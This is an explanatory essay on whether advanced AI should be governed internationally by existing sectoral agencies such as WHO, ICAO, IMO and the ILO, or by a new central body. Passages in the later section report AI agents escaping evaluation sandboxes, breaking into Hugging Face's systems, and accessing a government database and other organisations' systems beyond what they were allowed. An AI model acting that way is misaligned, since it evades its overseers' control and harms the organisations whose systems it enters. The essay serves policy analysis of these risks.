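# Sectoral agencies or a central body: who will govern advanced AI internationally

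## What sectoral agencies and a central AI body are

Several international organisations deal with artificial intelligence (AI) within their own fields. The World Health Organization (WHO) deals with it in medicine, for example, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in air transport. No worldwide organisation has authority over the most capable AI systems as such, and governments disagree about whether one should. In September 2026, more than 20 leaders issued a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, asking for mandatory safety testing and, as Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), a possible new institution with UN backing. The same month, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), US President Donald Trump brought together technology executives, who signed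 an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation. On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he wants it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. This list does not specify which organisation would do the work. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he hopes to see the framework within a year, though he leaves office at the end of December.

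A day later Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because "we acted to hold their makers to account" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The international bodies for these fields differ in legal status. ICAO and WHO are specialized agencies of the UN, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, is not.

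### How the UN system fits together

A specialized agency is an international organisation with its own treaty, members, budget and governing body, and an agreement linking it to the UN. Article 57 of the United Nations Charter provides for these links with organisations that governments have set up by agreement and that have "wide international responsibilities" in economic, social, health and related fields. Article 63 lets the Economic and Social Council, a committee of UN member states, negotiate the terms with each agency, subject to approval by the General Assembly. Under Article 58, the UN's role in the agencies' work is to "make recommendations" for co-ordinating their policies and activities.

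These articles provide for nothing stronger than recommendations, and Article 60 gives the responsibility to the General Assembly and the Council. The Secretary-General cannot command an agency. *Article 63*, an official United Nations study of early practice, describes how limited the agencies' obligations are. Under the standard clause, an agency need not comply with a formal UN recommendation, but it must put it before its own governing organ as soon as possible, consult the UN about it on request, and report in due course on what it did. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund negotiated even more independence. Their agreements describe each as an "independent international organization" and rule out any formal recommendation without reasonable prior consultation. So Guterres can ask the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for information and communication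 technologies, to take on some task in AI, but ITU's member states decide whether it will.

At the Council's first session, in 1946, some delegates wanted the agencies closely integrated under the Council's direct policy guidance. Others answered that the Council could not possibly manage a vast range of technical activities in detail, and their view largely prevailed. The UN did have some leverage when agreements were signed. The General Assembly approved ICAO's agreement only on condition that ICAO comply with any Assembly decision about Franco's Spain, and ICAO adopted an amendment to its founding convention as a result. Anyone who wants a new AI agency to answer to the UN would do well to settle the terms before it opens.

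A central AI body is a single international organisation with authority over advanced AI across all fields of use. It could itself be a UN specialized agency, since Article 59 of the UN Charter allows the UN to start negotiations among states to create new ones. The term "specialized agency" describes a body's legal tie to the UN, however much of a subject the body covers.

Other bodies have closer or looser ties to the UN. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) is a programme of the UN itself and has no founding treaty of its own. According to the UN's guide to its system, programmes rely on voluntary contributions, whereas specialized agencies also receive assessed ones, the fixed shares that members must pay. The same guide lists the IAEA and the World Trade Organization (WTO) as "related organizations". Each has its own treaty and members, but neither has an agreement under Articles 57 and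 63. The IAEA reports to the General Assembly and, on matters of international security, to the Security Council, which makes it an attractive model for people who regard AI as a security problem. Some bodies are outside the UN altogether, such as the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In the FSB, finance ministries, central banks and regulators from large economies agree on policies that do not legally bind them. ISO is a federation of national standards bodies that publishes voluntary technical standards. Any of these bodies that works in a single field is a sectoral agency in the broad sense, whether or not it belongs to the UN.

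### The systems in dispute

The dispute concerns general-purpose frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. A developer trains such a model once, by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers against text, images and computer code, and people then use it for many tasks in many sectors. The same model can summarise a patient's notes, write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in a port's computer network. A model at the frontier this year will fall behind it as better ones appear, so any legal definition needs a threshold that somebody keeps up to date.

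Most AI systems are narrower than this. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, contrasted the two kinds in a brief published the day before the Bridgetown summit. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel advised countries that they could benefit from "narrower, task-specific AI systems" or adapt openly available models to local needs, while ensuring guardrails for frontier models "before and during their deployment". Medical regulators are the obvious choice to oversee a program that only reads X-rays. But a frontier model exists before anyone has chosen a sector for it, and one of the main disputes is whether rules by sector can cover it at every stage from training to use.

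### Centralisation as a matter of degree

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI policy issues or technologies. They draw lessons for AI from the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements. They place trade near one end of the range, since most of it falls under the WTO, and environmental policy, with its hundreds of separate agreements, towards the other. In *Governance Fragmentation*, Biermann and Kim (2020), who study environmental governance, likewise argue that fragmentation is a matter of degree and that the two extremes are politically unrealistic.

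One objection to a central body is that AI is too varied a collection of technologies for one institution to govern. Cihon and colleagues find this important but not entirely convincing, because "environment" and "energy" have equally unclear boundaries and countries run ministries for both. A central body could also cover only high-risk uses, such as cyberwarfare, or only the computing hardware used to train large models.

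It helps to divide governance into five functions, because a body can be central for one of them and absent from the rest.

| Function | What it involves | A familiar case outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | Weighing research so that governments start from the same facts | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Setting standards | Writing the rules or technical requirements | ICAO's standards for air transport |
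| Verification | Checking by inspection, data or tests that states or companies keep their promises | IAEA inspections of nuclear sites |
| Emergency response | Raising the alarm and coordinating action when something goes wrong | WHO's declarations of international health emergencies |
| Enforcement | Attaching a cost to breaking the rules | Trade retaliation that the WTO authorises |

A central body already performs the first function for AI. The UN's scientific panel informs governments but does not write rules. It presented its preliminary report in Geneva in July 2026, on the opening day of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to all countries, and warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI capabilities (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026).

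People who want more international governance often want different functions handled in different places. The Security Council heard several proposals on 23 September, summarised in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them. Sam Altman, head of the AI developer OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei, head of its rival Anthropic, proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models. At the Bridgetown summit, by contrast, Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley wanted her own government to be able to cut off access to a foreign model in an emergency, and said the right to do so should be "a condition of the sale".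 In a message to the same summit, reported by allAfrica, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before entering a market, which would leave enforcement with whoever controls the market.

These positions are compatible. A central body could assess evidence and collect incident reports, while sectoral agencies write standards for hospitals and aircraft and national governments handle enforcement. A government that opposes a "central AI body" may object only to central enforcement, so counting anyone as for or against such a body requires knowing which function they mean.

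### Six considerations

Cihon and colleagues weigh six considerations. They think two favour centralisation, two count against it, and two depend on how states design the body.

One argument for a central AI body is that it could have more political power than separate sectoral agencies. The chief example is the WTO, whose rules carry such weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Where no body has final authority, treaties can undermine one another. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace the chemicals it restricted with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments needed almost three decades to agree on a correction. However, an AI body with as much weight as the WTO might deter health or labour agencies from writing rules that their own fields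 need.

Efficiency and participation are also reasons to favour a central body. Each separate forum needs its own secretariat, reports and machine-learning experts, who are scarce, and attending them all takes a lot of travel. Rich states and large companies can keep up with many forums, but small states and campaign groups often cannot. The first Global Dialogue offers some support for the participation argument. Delegations from 163 countries attended, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, and Guterres has said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. Still, attending a two-day meeting commits a government to much less than joining a regulator would.

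Two objections to a central body are that it would be slow and brittle. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), while the round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months. The GATT comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because both negotiations took place under the same agreement, and the difference reflects the number of parties and the size of the agenda more than the degree of centralisation. Brittleness is the stronger objection. A single body gives lobbyists a single target, its failure would discredit later and better proposals, and if it survives without achieving anything it may block them. The authors add that powerful players can also capture a system of many separate bodies, because only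 they can afford to send people to every meeting. They think brittleness depends largely on design, and that periodic renegotiation or expiry dates could reduce it.

The other argument against centralisation is the trade-off between depth and breadth. Depth is how much an agreement requires of its members, and breadth is how many of the states that matter belong to it. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change gave up most binding obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left. The trade-off would be especially hard for a central AI body, because its value depends on having both strict rules and wide membership, and the leading AI powers have resisted strict rules on related subjects such as cyberwarfare. Separate, smaller treaties would let those powers accept some commitments and refuse others.

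Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give the desired answer, and its effect depends on the case. Developed countries moved intellectual property from a UN trade and development body to a specialized agency and then to the WTO, despite protests from poorer states. But campaigners who left a stalled UN forum on conventional weapons obtained a treaty banning landmines. In an early example involving AI, Canada and France proposed an international panel on the technology in 2018, the United States blocked it in the G7 group of large economies, and the talks moved to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries.

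The case for a central body is equally mixed on policy coordination. A central body reduces conflicting mandates, but separate bodies sometimes organise themselves, as numerous trade agreements did when they coalesced into the WTO over decades. Waiting for this to happen would be more harmful with AI because rules on computing power or data would affect almost every use of the technology at once, so sectoral bodies cannot easily leave those inputs to others.

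The first recommendation is to judge a central institution by its exact design. An adaptable, powerful body with a manageable mandate would be beneficial, but locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". The second is to monitor the existing patchwork of bodies, which the authors expected to last for the time being, and use the results to decide whether to centralise further. Monitors would look for conflicts between different bodies' rules, active coordination, and signs that bodies were filling gaps unprompted. The OECD or the UN board of agency heads could review the findings regularly.

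The journal version of the paper, *Fragmentation and the Future*, keeps both recommendations and applies the trade-offs to high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The conference version already contains the elements of that case. Institutional design matters more as AI becomes more advanced. International law does not clearly cover high-level machine intelligence, and forum shopping could delay rules when time is short, which are both reasons to want a central body. But the technology could also quickly shift the risks beyond an older institution's mandate, which is a reason to fear a central body designed too early or too narrowly.

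### What will happen and what would work

The advice to monitor fragmentation rests on a forecast that fragmentation will continue. Writers on AI governance often confuse this forecast with the separate question of whether fragmentation would work well. Klein and Patrick (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, made only the forecast. They wrote that the world would probably end up with a regime complex, meaning several overlapping institutions with none in charge, rather than a single tidy solution. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* makes a similar forecast but also advises embracing fragmentation. That advice needs its own argument, because the most likely arrangement may not be the best one.

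So far the forecast has held up. In July 2026, six years after Cihon and colleagues called for monitoring, *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) still discussed the next steps for a framework to map the patchwork. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that the UN's panel and dialogue come up for review only in 2027 or 2028, and that persuading the US government to invest in the UN is "an extremely uphill task". This is good evidence about what governments will do, but not about whether a central body would perform well if they created one.

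Forecasts can also influence the outcome, because a government that keeps hearing that no common body will be created has less reason to work for one. In *The Politics of Inevitability*, Schoemaker (2026) describes competing US-led, China-led and UN-led models of AI governance, and argues that presenting the choice as already made pushes poorer countries to align with a powerful bloc.

The two questions overlap on membership. A body that inspects AI developers can do little if the countries where those developers work don't join, so the odds of their joining affect how well the body would perform. Even so, one can still ask which functions a central body with a given set of members would carry out better than existing agencies.

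## The case for leaving AI to the existing agencies

The idea of giving each international task its own organisation is older than the UN. The political scientist David Mitrany set it out in 1943 in the pamphlet *A Working Peace System*. Planners were debating what should replace the League of Nations, and some wanted a federation of states with a constitution. Mitrany doubted that states would hand over enough power to make a federation work. He proposed starting with practical needs that countries already shared, and giving each need a separate organisation with only the powers it required. Membership would also depend on the task, so railways might need a continental organisation and aviation a worldwide one. Political scientists call this approach functionalism. *David Mitrany and South-East Europe* (Ashworth, 2006) credits it with influencing how the UN's specialized agencies were organised.

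Critics think Mitrany trusted experts too much. According to *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, a French reassessment, his faith in common needs implies that experts can resolve political conflicts by debating them. One modern defence, *International functionalism and democracy*, gives up that claim but keeps the principle that an institution's form and authority should follow its function. It accepts that such agencies will still have political conflicts. This more modest version is the one to test on AI, because governments have already disagreed about the technology inside the agencies.

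Mitrany's functionalist principle would also support creating an agency to govern the training of frontier models, if that training is a task with needs of its own. People who want to leave AI to the existing agencies therefore have to hold that AI is a tool, like electricity or ordinary software, and that governance should be divided according to the activities in which people use it.

### The argument in steps

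Supporters of the existing agencies argue that AI mostly harms people when somebody uses it, and that the use determines how serious a mistake is. A false statement can kill if it concerns a drug dose but is only a nuisance if it concerns a restaurant's opening hours. The fullest account of the agencies' position is the *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024), published by the UN Chief Executives Board, which brings together the heads of UN organisations under the Secretary-General. The Board points out that nobody can foresee every outcome of a general-purpose model, so it is hard to define safety thresholds for one. Medical and maritime regulators already have thresholds for their own fields. The premise that harm comes mostly from use is less convincing for dangers that arise before deployment, such as a model that evades its developer's control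 during testing.

The existing agencies know their fields. ITU writes AI standards with WHO for health and with the Food and Agriculture Organization for farming, because telecommunications engineers cannot judge a cancer test or a crop forecast alone. The UN Chief Executives Board reports that WHO won support from member states by tying its AI work to particular uses, such as screening for cervical cancer. A new AI body would have to hire or borrow this knowledge for every field it entered. The agencies, however, are short of AI expertise, and the Board recommends building it up inside the UN.

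Existing agencies can also rely on treaties and national regulators. ICAO works under the Chicago Convention of 1944, and its members must comply with its standards unless they register disapproval or notify it of a difference. National aviation authorities then apply those standards to airlines. A new body would start without this network, and governments would first have to negotiate and ratify its treaty.

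Narrow tasks are also supposed to attract less political conflict. The UN Chief Executives Board points to the Montreal Protocol and WHO's tobacco treaty, where negotiators could agree partly because the demands were specific, such as replacing certain chemicals in refrigerators or banning smoking in public places. The Board hopes for "small but material wins in shorter time frames" on AI. But the Montreal Protocol is an awkward example for the sectoral approach, because it restricts the production of a class of chemicals whatever industry uses them. That is closer to regulating the development of AI models than to regulating the use of AI in hospitals.

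Events in 2026 partly support the claim about political conflict. The United States voted against a labour treaty with rules on automated management, yet its Coast Guard describes the country as a leader in the talks on autonomous ships. Both subjects were narrow, but the labour treaty gave workers new rights against companies, and employers' representatives fought for looser rules.

Finally, separate agencies keep a failure in one sector from spreading to others. ICAO's members decided in 2025 that it was too early for detailed rules on AI, but IMO, the UN agency for shipping, still adopted a code for autonomous ships eight months later. With a single transport agency, doubts about aircraft could have delayed the rules for ships. Separation helps less if the fault lies in a model that many sectors share, because each agency would see only its own part of the problem.

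Leaving AI to the existing agencies is also the default. They will keep working on it whether or not governments create anything else, but this does not show that they can manage alone.

### What the UN's own survey found

For the white paper, a working group led by ITU and UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture) sent a survey to 57 UN entities, received 45 responses and interviewed ten of the entities. Respondents named more than 50 laws and other instruments that apply to AI directly or cover related subjects such as data, copyright, labour and human rights.

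An annex to the white paper sorts these instruments by legal force and by how closely they concern AI. It classes some as "on AI" but marks none of those as binding. The binding instruments are mostly older treaties with a wider scope, including the two main human rights covenants, the Chicago Convention and several conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO). These treaties still apply to uses of AI. For example, a state that has ratified the ILO's 1958 convention against discrimination in employment has the same duties whether a manager or a computer program turns an applicant down, but the convention does not help a regulator test the program.

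The working group concluded that the UN should continue with a networked approach and that guidance for individual sectors was essential. It did not think sector rules were enough for everything, and saw a case for minimum safety standards and certification that countries would coordinate globally, especially for high-risk AI. It expected certification to differ by sector, with agencies working together on general-purpose systems.

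The agencies described their own work in the survey, and the UN Chief Executives Board explicitly does not assess the quality of the instruments. The survey is therefore good evidence that mandates covering AI exist, but weak evidence that they are effective. *Governing AI for Humanity*, an expert report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI for Secretary-General António Guterres, found that coordination on AI was lacking within the UN system.

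### What the agencies have done so far

Much of the agencies' work on AI consists of using it. Of the 45 entities that answered the survey, 37 were using AI or exploring how they might. The UN Development Programme helped Rwanda to deploy five robots in COVID-19 treatment centres and at Kigali airport. The UN's list of AI activities for 2022 contained nearly 300 projects. Such projects may do a lot of good, but they place no duties on anyone outside the agencies, and neither do the policies that agencies write for their own staff. Of the three pillars in ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), only "Standards and Policy" is about rules for others, while the other two cover practical solutions and training.

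The table leaves out projects of this kind.

| Agency | Main instrument | Adopted | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Guidance on large multimodal models in health | 2024 | Advice to governments and companies |
| ICAO | No general AI framework; its Assembly urged caution | – | The Chicago Convention still applies to aircraft that use AI |
| IMO | Safety code for autonomous cargo ships | May 2026 | Voluntary, with a binding version planned for 2032 |
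| ITU | Over 100 technical standards on AI | By 2024 | Voluntary unless national law requires them |
| UNESCO | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 2021 | Non-binding |
| ILO | Convention No. 193, on work through digital platforms | June 2026 | Binding only on states that ratify it |

WHO comes closest to dealing with frontier models. It has issued guidance on large multimodal models, which are general-purpose systems that can take in more than one kind of data, such as text and images, and produce varied outputs. The guidance contains over 40 recommendations and, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes, covers the design of these models as well as their deployment. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, WHO wants governments, among other things, to provide public computing power and data sets to developers who agree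 to follow ethical principles, and to use laws and regulations to control the models used in health care, regardless of risk. For narrower medical software, WHO's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* lists a separate framework for how developers should train, validate and evaluate their products.

UNESCO's Recommendation has the widest scope of these, covering AI systems from research to disposal. All 193 member states adopted it in November 2021. UNESCO also helps governments compare their laws and institutions with it. By 2024 about 50 countries were taking part in these assessments, and Chile's produced advice to update its data protection and cybersecurity laws.

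ITU's standards are more technical and cover matters such as managing telecommunications networks. The agency's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, argued in September 2026 that standards can turn broad commitments on AI safety into practical requirements, as Stokel-Walker reports. Companies may ignore these standards unless a national law makes them compulsory, and the Financial Stability Board's policies are voluntary too.

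ICAO has been the most cautious. According to its *Review Outcomes of 42nd Session of the Assembly* (2026), several papers at its 2025 meeting asked for comprehensive rules on AI, but some states wanted ICAO to start with a strategic vision and called a regulatory framework "premature". The committee urged members not to be too prescriptive at this stage. ICAO moves faster when the technology is better defined. In March 2026 its panel on remotely piloted aircraft, which still have a human pilot on the ground, was reaching the final stage of its basic technical provisions, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO “agrees foundational principles of RPAS integration”* (2026).

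The ILO has gone furthest in law. Its Convention No. 193 covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and workers who label data for AI developers. It requires companies to tell workers about automated systems that monitor them, evaluate them or make decisions about their work. A worker who loses pay or access to the platform through a significant automated decision can request a written explanation and a review with appropriate human involvement. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) gives the vote as 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand voted against, and the United Kingdom abstained.

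The ILO's governing body put the subject on the agenda in 2023, so the process took three years, which is quick for a treaty. Negotiators ran out of time for a companion document with detailed guidance on implementation. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026) stresses that the convention becomes enforceable in a country only after that country ratifies it. The 406 votes therefore show wide support for the text but do not oblige any country to follow it.

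### The code for autonomous ships

IMO's code for autonomous ships shows in more detail how a sectoral agency can deal with a new technology. Until 2026, operators of these ships relied on experimental approvals and arrangements with individual flag states, the countries where ships are registered, according to the shipping news site gCaptain (2026). IMO began work in 2018. Its committees on safety, law and the facilitation of maritime traffic each reviewed the treaties they oversee to decide how these should apply to ships with little or no crew, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). Years of negotiation and trials at sea followed. The Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code in May 2026, and it took effect as a voluntary instrument on 1 July.

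The code covers cargo ships with a gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) of 500 or more. It supplements the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) calls the code "goal-based", meaning that it sets the results a ship must achieve and leaves designers some freedom in how to achieve them. Its overall goal is for autonomous and remotely controlled ships to be as safe, secure and clean as conventional ones.

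The code requires those responsible for a ship to assess its risks and protect its systems against cyberattack. It also sets requirements for navigation, fire safety, search and rescue, and the communication links on which the ship depends. For ships run from a remote operations centre, it regulates how the centre and the ship work together. The master, the officer in command, keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when ashore.

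In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) finds several gaps in an advanced draft of the code. The draft defines an autonomous ship as one whose systems can work without human help, but it also requires human oversight and a minimum number of people on board. Friedman therefore doubts whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. The draft also leaves unclear whether a remote operations centre may run without people. The IMO could settle both points in a later version.

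Other gaps are harder for IMO to close because they involve the wider law of the sea, and its Maritime Safety Committee is a technical body. Foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" through a country's territorial waters, but they lose it if they gather information that harms the country's security. An autonomous ship's sensors might gather such information without anyone intending it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also defines marine pollution as caused by humans, so Friedman asks whether a spill caused by a machine acting alone would count. The draft mentions the convention but doesn't resolve these questions. On cybersecurity, it mainly covers dangers to the ship's systems and contains little about dangers those systems might create for others.

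IMO intends the voluntary code as a trial. In December 2026 the committee is due to work on a framework for an "experience-building phase", in which IMO will collect and analyse data on how the code performs. Work on a mandatory version should begin in 2028. IMO expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030 and to bring it into force on 1 January 2032, fourteen years after the first reviews. That pace may be acceptable for ships, which stay in service for decades.

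IMO had a large head start. National authorities already inspected ships for compliance with SOLAS, so governments did not need to set up a new inspectorate. Because the code sets required results, it can apply to many different control systems, including ones nobody has built yet. But it gives IMO no authority over the developer of a general-purpose model that somebody later installs on a ship.

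### Whether guidance becomes law

The main objection to relying on the agencies is that most of their output is soft law and covers applications rather than the models themselves. The second point is not quite right, since WHO's guidance covers the design of general-purpose models and UNESCO's Recommendation starts with research, but both are non-binding. The ILO treaty can bind states, and the ships code is on its way to doing so, but each covers only one area of use. None of the six agencies has a binding instrument that covers the development of frontier models.

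In reply to the first half of the objection, supporters argue that binding national rules often follow an agency's guidance. The UN Chief Executives Board notes that ICAO, IMO and WHO have no legal power to enforce their standards, yet many countries' laws refer to those standards as minimum requirements. In its main example, US authorities can bar a flight from American airspace if it does not meet ICAO standards.

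This example is weaker evidence than it seems. ICAO's standards are more than guidance, because members must follow them unless they formally opt out. Airlines also have a strong commercial reason to comply, since they cannot serve the American market otherwise. The Board itself warns against taking the comparison too far. Governments spent decades agreeing on what makes an aircraft safe, and they still disagree about safety thresholds for AI. Aircraft must pass checks before they can fly, whereas developers release new AI systems very quickly, sometimes in a form that anyone can download.

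WHO's prequalification of vaccines is a better test, because WHO cannot force a manufacturer to take part. WHO evaluates a vaccine against international standards and inspects sites where necessary, while national regulators handle oversight, testing and release. UN agencies that buy vaccines for poorer countries rely on the results, so a manufacturer that stays out loses customers. WHO changes companies' behavior without enforcement powers, but it needs large buyers and competent national regulators.

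There is much less evidence for AI. The UN Chief Executives Board mentions that some states were considering putting a framework on police use of facial recognition into national law. The framework came from the UN's crime research institute, Interpol, the World Economic Forum and the Dutch police. Scotland has used UNICEF's guidance on AI and children in its national AI strategy. Neither example shows guidance becoming law, because the states may never adopt the framework and a strategy is not a law. The Board also gives no figures for guidance that governments have ignored, so its examples cannot show that guidance "often" becomes law. Its list of AI risks includes the spread of principles without effective enforcement.

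The ships code is a more dependable route, because IMO has set dates for turning voluntary rules into binding ones and plans to gather evidence in between. Other agencies could do the same if they have a suitable treaty and national inspectors to apply the rules. In medicine, the equivalent of a ship inspection is a regulator's approval of a device or a hospital's decision to buy it. WHO's guidance will affect practice to the extent that regulators and hospitals make following it a condition of approval or purchase.

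## The case for a central international AI body

Supporters of a central AI body argue that somebody must govern general-purpose models themselves, as well as the products that use them. A hospital can refuse to buy a diagnostic program and a port can turn away a ship, but neither has any say in how a developer trained the AI model inside either one. Supporters can accept that medical regulators should judge medical products, but they think one international organisation would govern the underlying models better than a dozen would.

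### Why one body

Many sectors rely on the same few frontier models, so a single flaw could cause problems for several agencies at once. Some abilities also fall outside any one sector. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of searching computer code for weaknesses and reinventing dangerous chemicals, which people could use against targets anywhere. Every sectoral agency could test for these abilities, but they would all run the same tests on the same model.

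Only a handful of companies build such models, so a regulator could deal with a few developers instead of the many thousands of businesses that use their products. This is a good reason to regulate developers, but the governments of the countries where they work could license them without an international body. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) argues that national rules would not be enough, because a government may relax its rules to help its own companies, others may then do the same, and the harm crosses borders. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, had accessed a government health statistics database, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026). Australia has no authority over how an American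 company develops its agents in the United States.

A central body could also let agencies and governments share expertise. It could test a model once and send the results to all those that needed them, including small states that could never afford a testing laboratory. The agencies would still need AI specialists, because a test of whether a model helps people make weapons is little help to a medical regulator who needs to know whether it reads X-rays correctly. Ho and colleagues also warn that a joint international research project might draw safety researchers away from frontier AI companies.

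Some checks have to happen before release, because once a developer publishes a model's files or a thief copies them, nobody can reliably get them back, and running a model takes much less computing power than training it. Trager and colleagues therefore want regulation to begin before training. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that new models should have to undergo third-party testing and that governments should be able to block those with unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*.

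Even a check just before release can come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from the isolated environments in which the company was evaluating them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed the incident and counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic has described four cases in which its models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. Preventing such accidents would require rules on how companies test models internally, and no sectoral agency has a binding instrument on that.

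Finally, supporters want an organisation with a recognised right to call governments together quickly if a model turned out to have a dangerous new ability. The UN Security Council can already meet on threats to international peace. It held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026, about two months after the attack on Hugging Face. France, which held the presidency that month, called the meeting and argued that the subject fell within the Council's remit because AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. An AI body could have that remit from the start and could agree in advance on what would trigger a meeting, though the right to convene states would not allow it to make them act.

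### What the body would do

Ho and colleagues, who included staff of the AI developers Google DeepMind and OpenAI, list eight functions that may need to be performed internationally. Four concern research and access: supporting safety research, building expert consensus, developing frontier systems, and distributing access to them. The others are setting safety standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power.

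They sort these functions into four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence, much as the UN's scientific panel now does. An AI Safety Project would give researchers from many countries computing power and access to models, along the lines of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced systems for countries that cannot develop their own. The Advanced AI Governance Organization would write standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor whether they do. Most people who argue about a central AI body have this last institution in mind.

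The institutions could support one another. For example, access to the Collaborative's systems could reward countries for accepting the Governance Organization's rules. But a general-purpose system useful enough to attract members may also be useful for attacks, so the reward could spread the abilities that the rules are meant to contain.

The least intrusive form of monitoring would have governments report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement. A stricter body would check whether each government had adopted the rules and was enforcing them, roughly as ICAO and IMO do. The strictest would detect large data centres and send inspectors, partly like the IAEA. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. They point out that negotiations on verification are always difficult and often fail, as they did for the Biological Weapons Convention.

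Ho and colleagues also acknowledge other problems. International standards take a long time to write, and AI changes quickly. A small group of countries with frontier developers could deal with urgent risks first, but other countries may be reluctant to join a group whose rules they did not write. The organisation would also have to decide which systems to leave alone, since billions of people use AI every day and last year's frontier models are already widely available. Ho and colleagues argue for performing certain functions internationally but do not settle whether new or existing organisations should take on the work, so their argument does not establish the need for one new body.

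### From a standard to a trade ban

Trager and colleagues work out one design in much more detail. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries, not companies or individual models. It would cover civilian AI only, because they expect progress on military systems to be slower. They borrow from ICAO, IMO and the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. The system would work as follows:

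1. The IAIO and national regulators agree on minimum standards for advanced AI.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the power to enforce them.
3. The IAIO audits the country. It checks whether the law contains the standards and whether the regulator can reliably enforce them.
4. If the country passes, the IAIO certifies it.
5. Participating countries ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips and other inputs.

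National law would require three kinds of licence. The first is for frontier models that take more than a set amount of computation to develop, such as 10^24 operations. Before training begins, the developer would tell its regulator about the training method, data and hardware, and the developer or a third party would evaluate the risks. Companies that train large models would need a separate licence, which would depend on their security and past compliance.

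Data centres above a certain size, perhaps 1,000 high-end chips, would also need a licence. They could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies or projects, and they would have to account for the chips they bought and report customers who trained frontier models. A regulator could then compare the large training runs a developer declared with the data centre's records and identify any discrepancies.

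Certifying countries has practical advantages. National officials would deal with the companies, so international inspectors would have less opportunity to learn trade secrets or pass them to a rival state. A government without the staff to supervise its companies could ask the IAIO to monitor them.

The trade ban gives countries a reason to comply, much as access to American airspace gives them a reason to meet ICAO's standards. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties linked to trade were much more likely to have their intended effects. In a stronger version of the design, a country could keep its certificate only if its own law imposed the import and export restrictions. Enforcement would then be the default, and governments would have to act to avoid it. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to launch and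 that the departure of a few large markets could unravel it.

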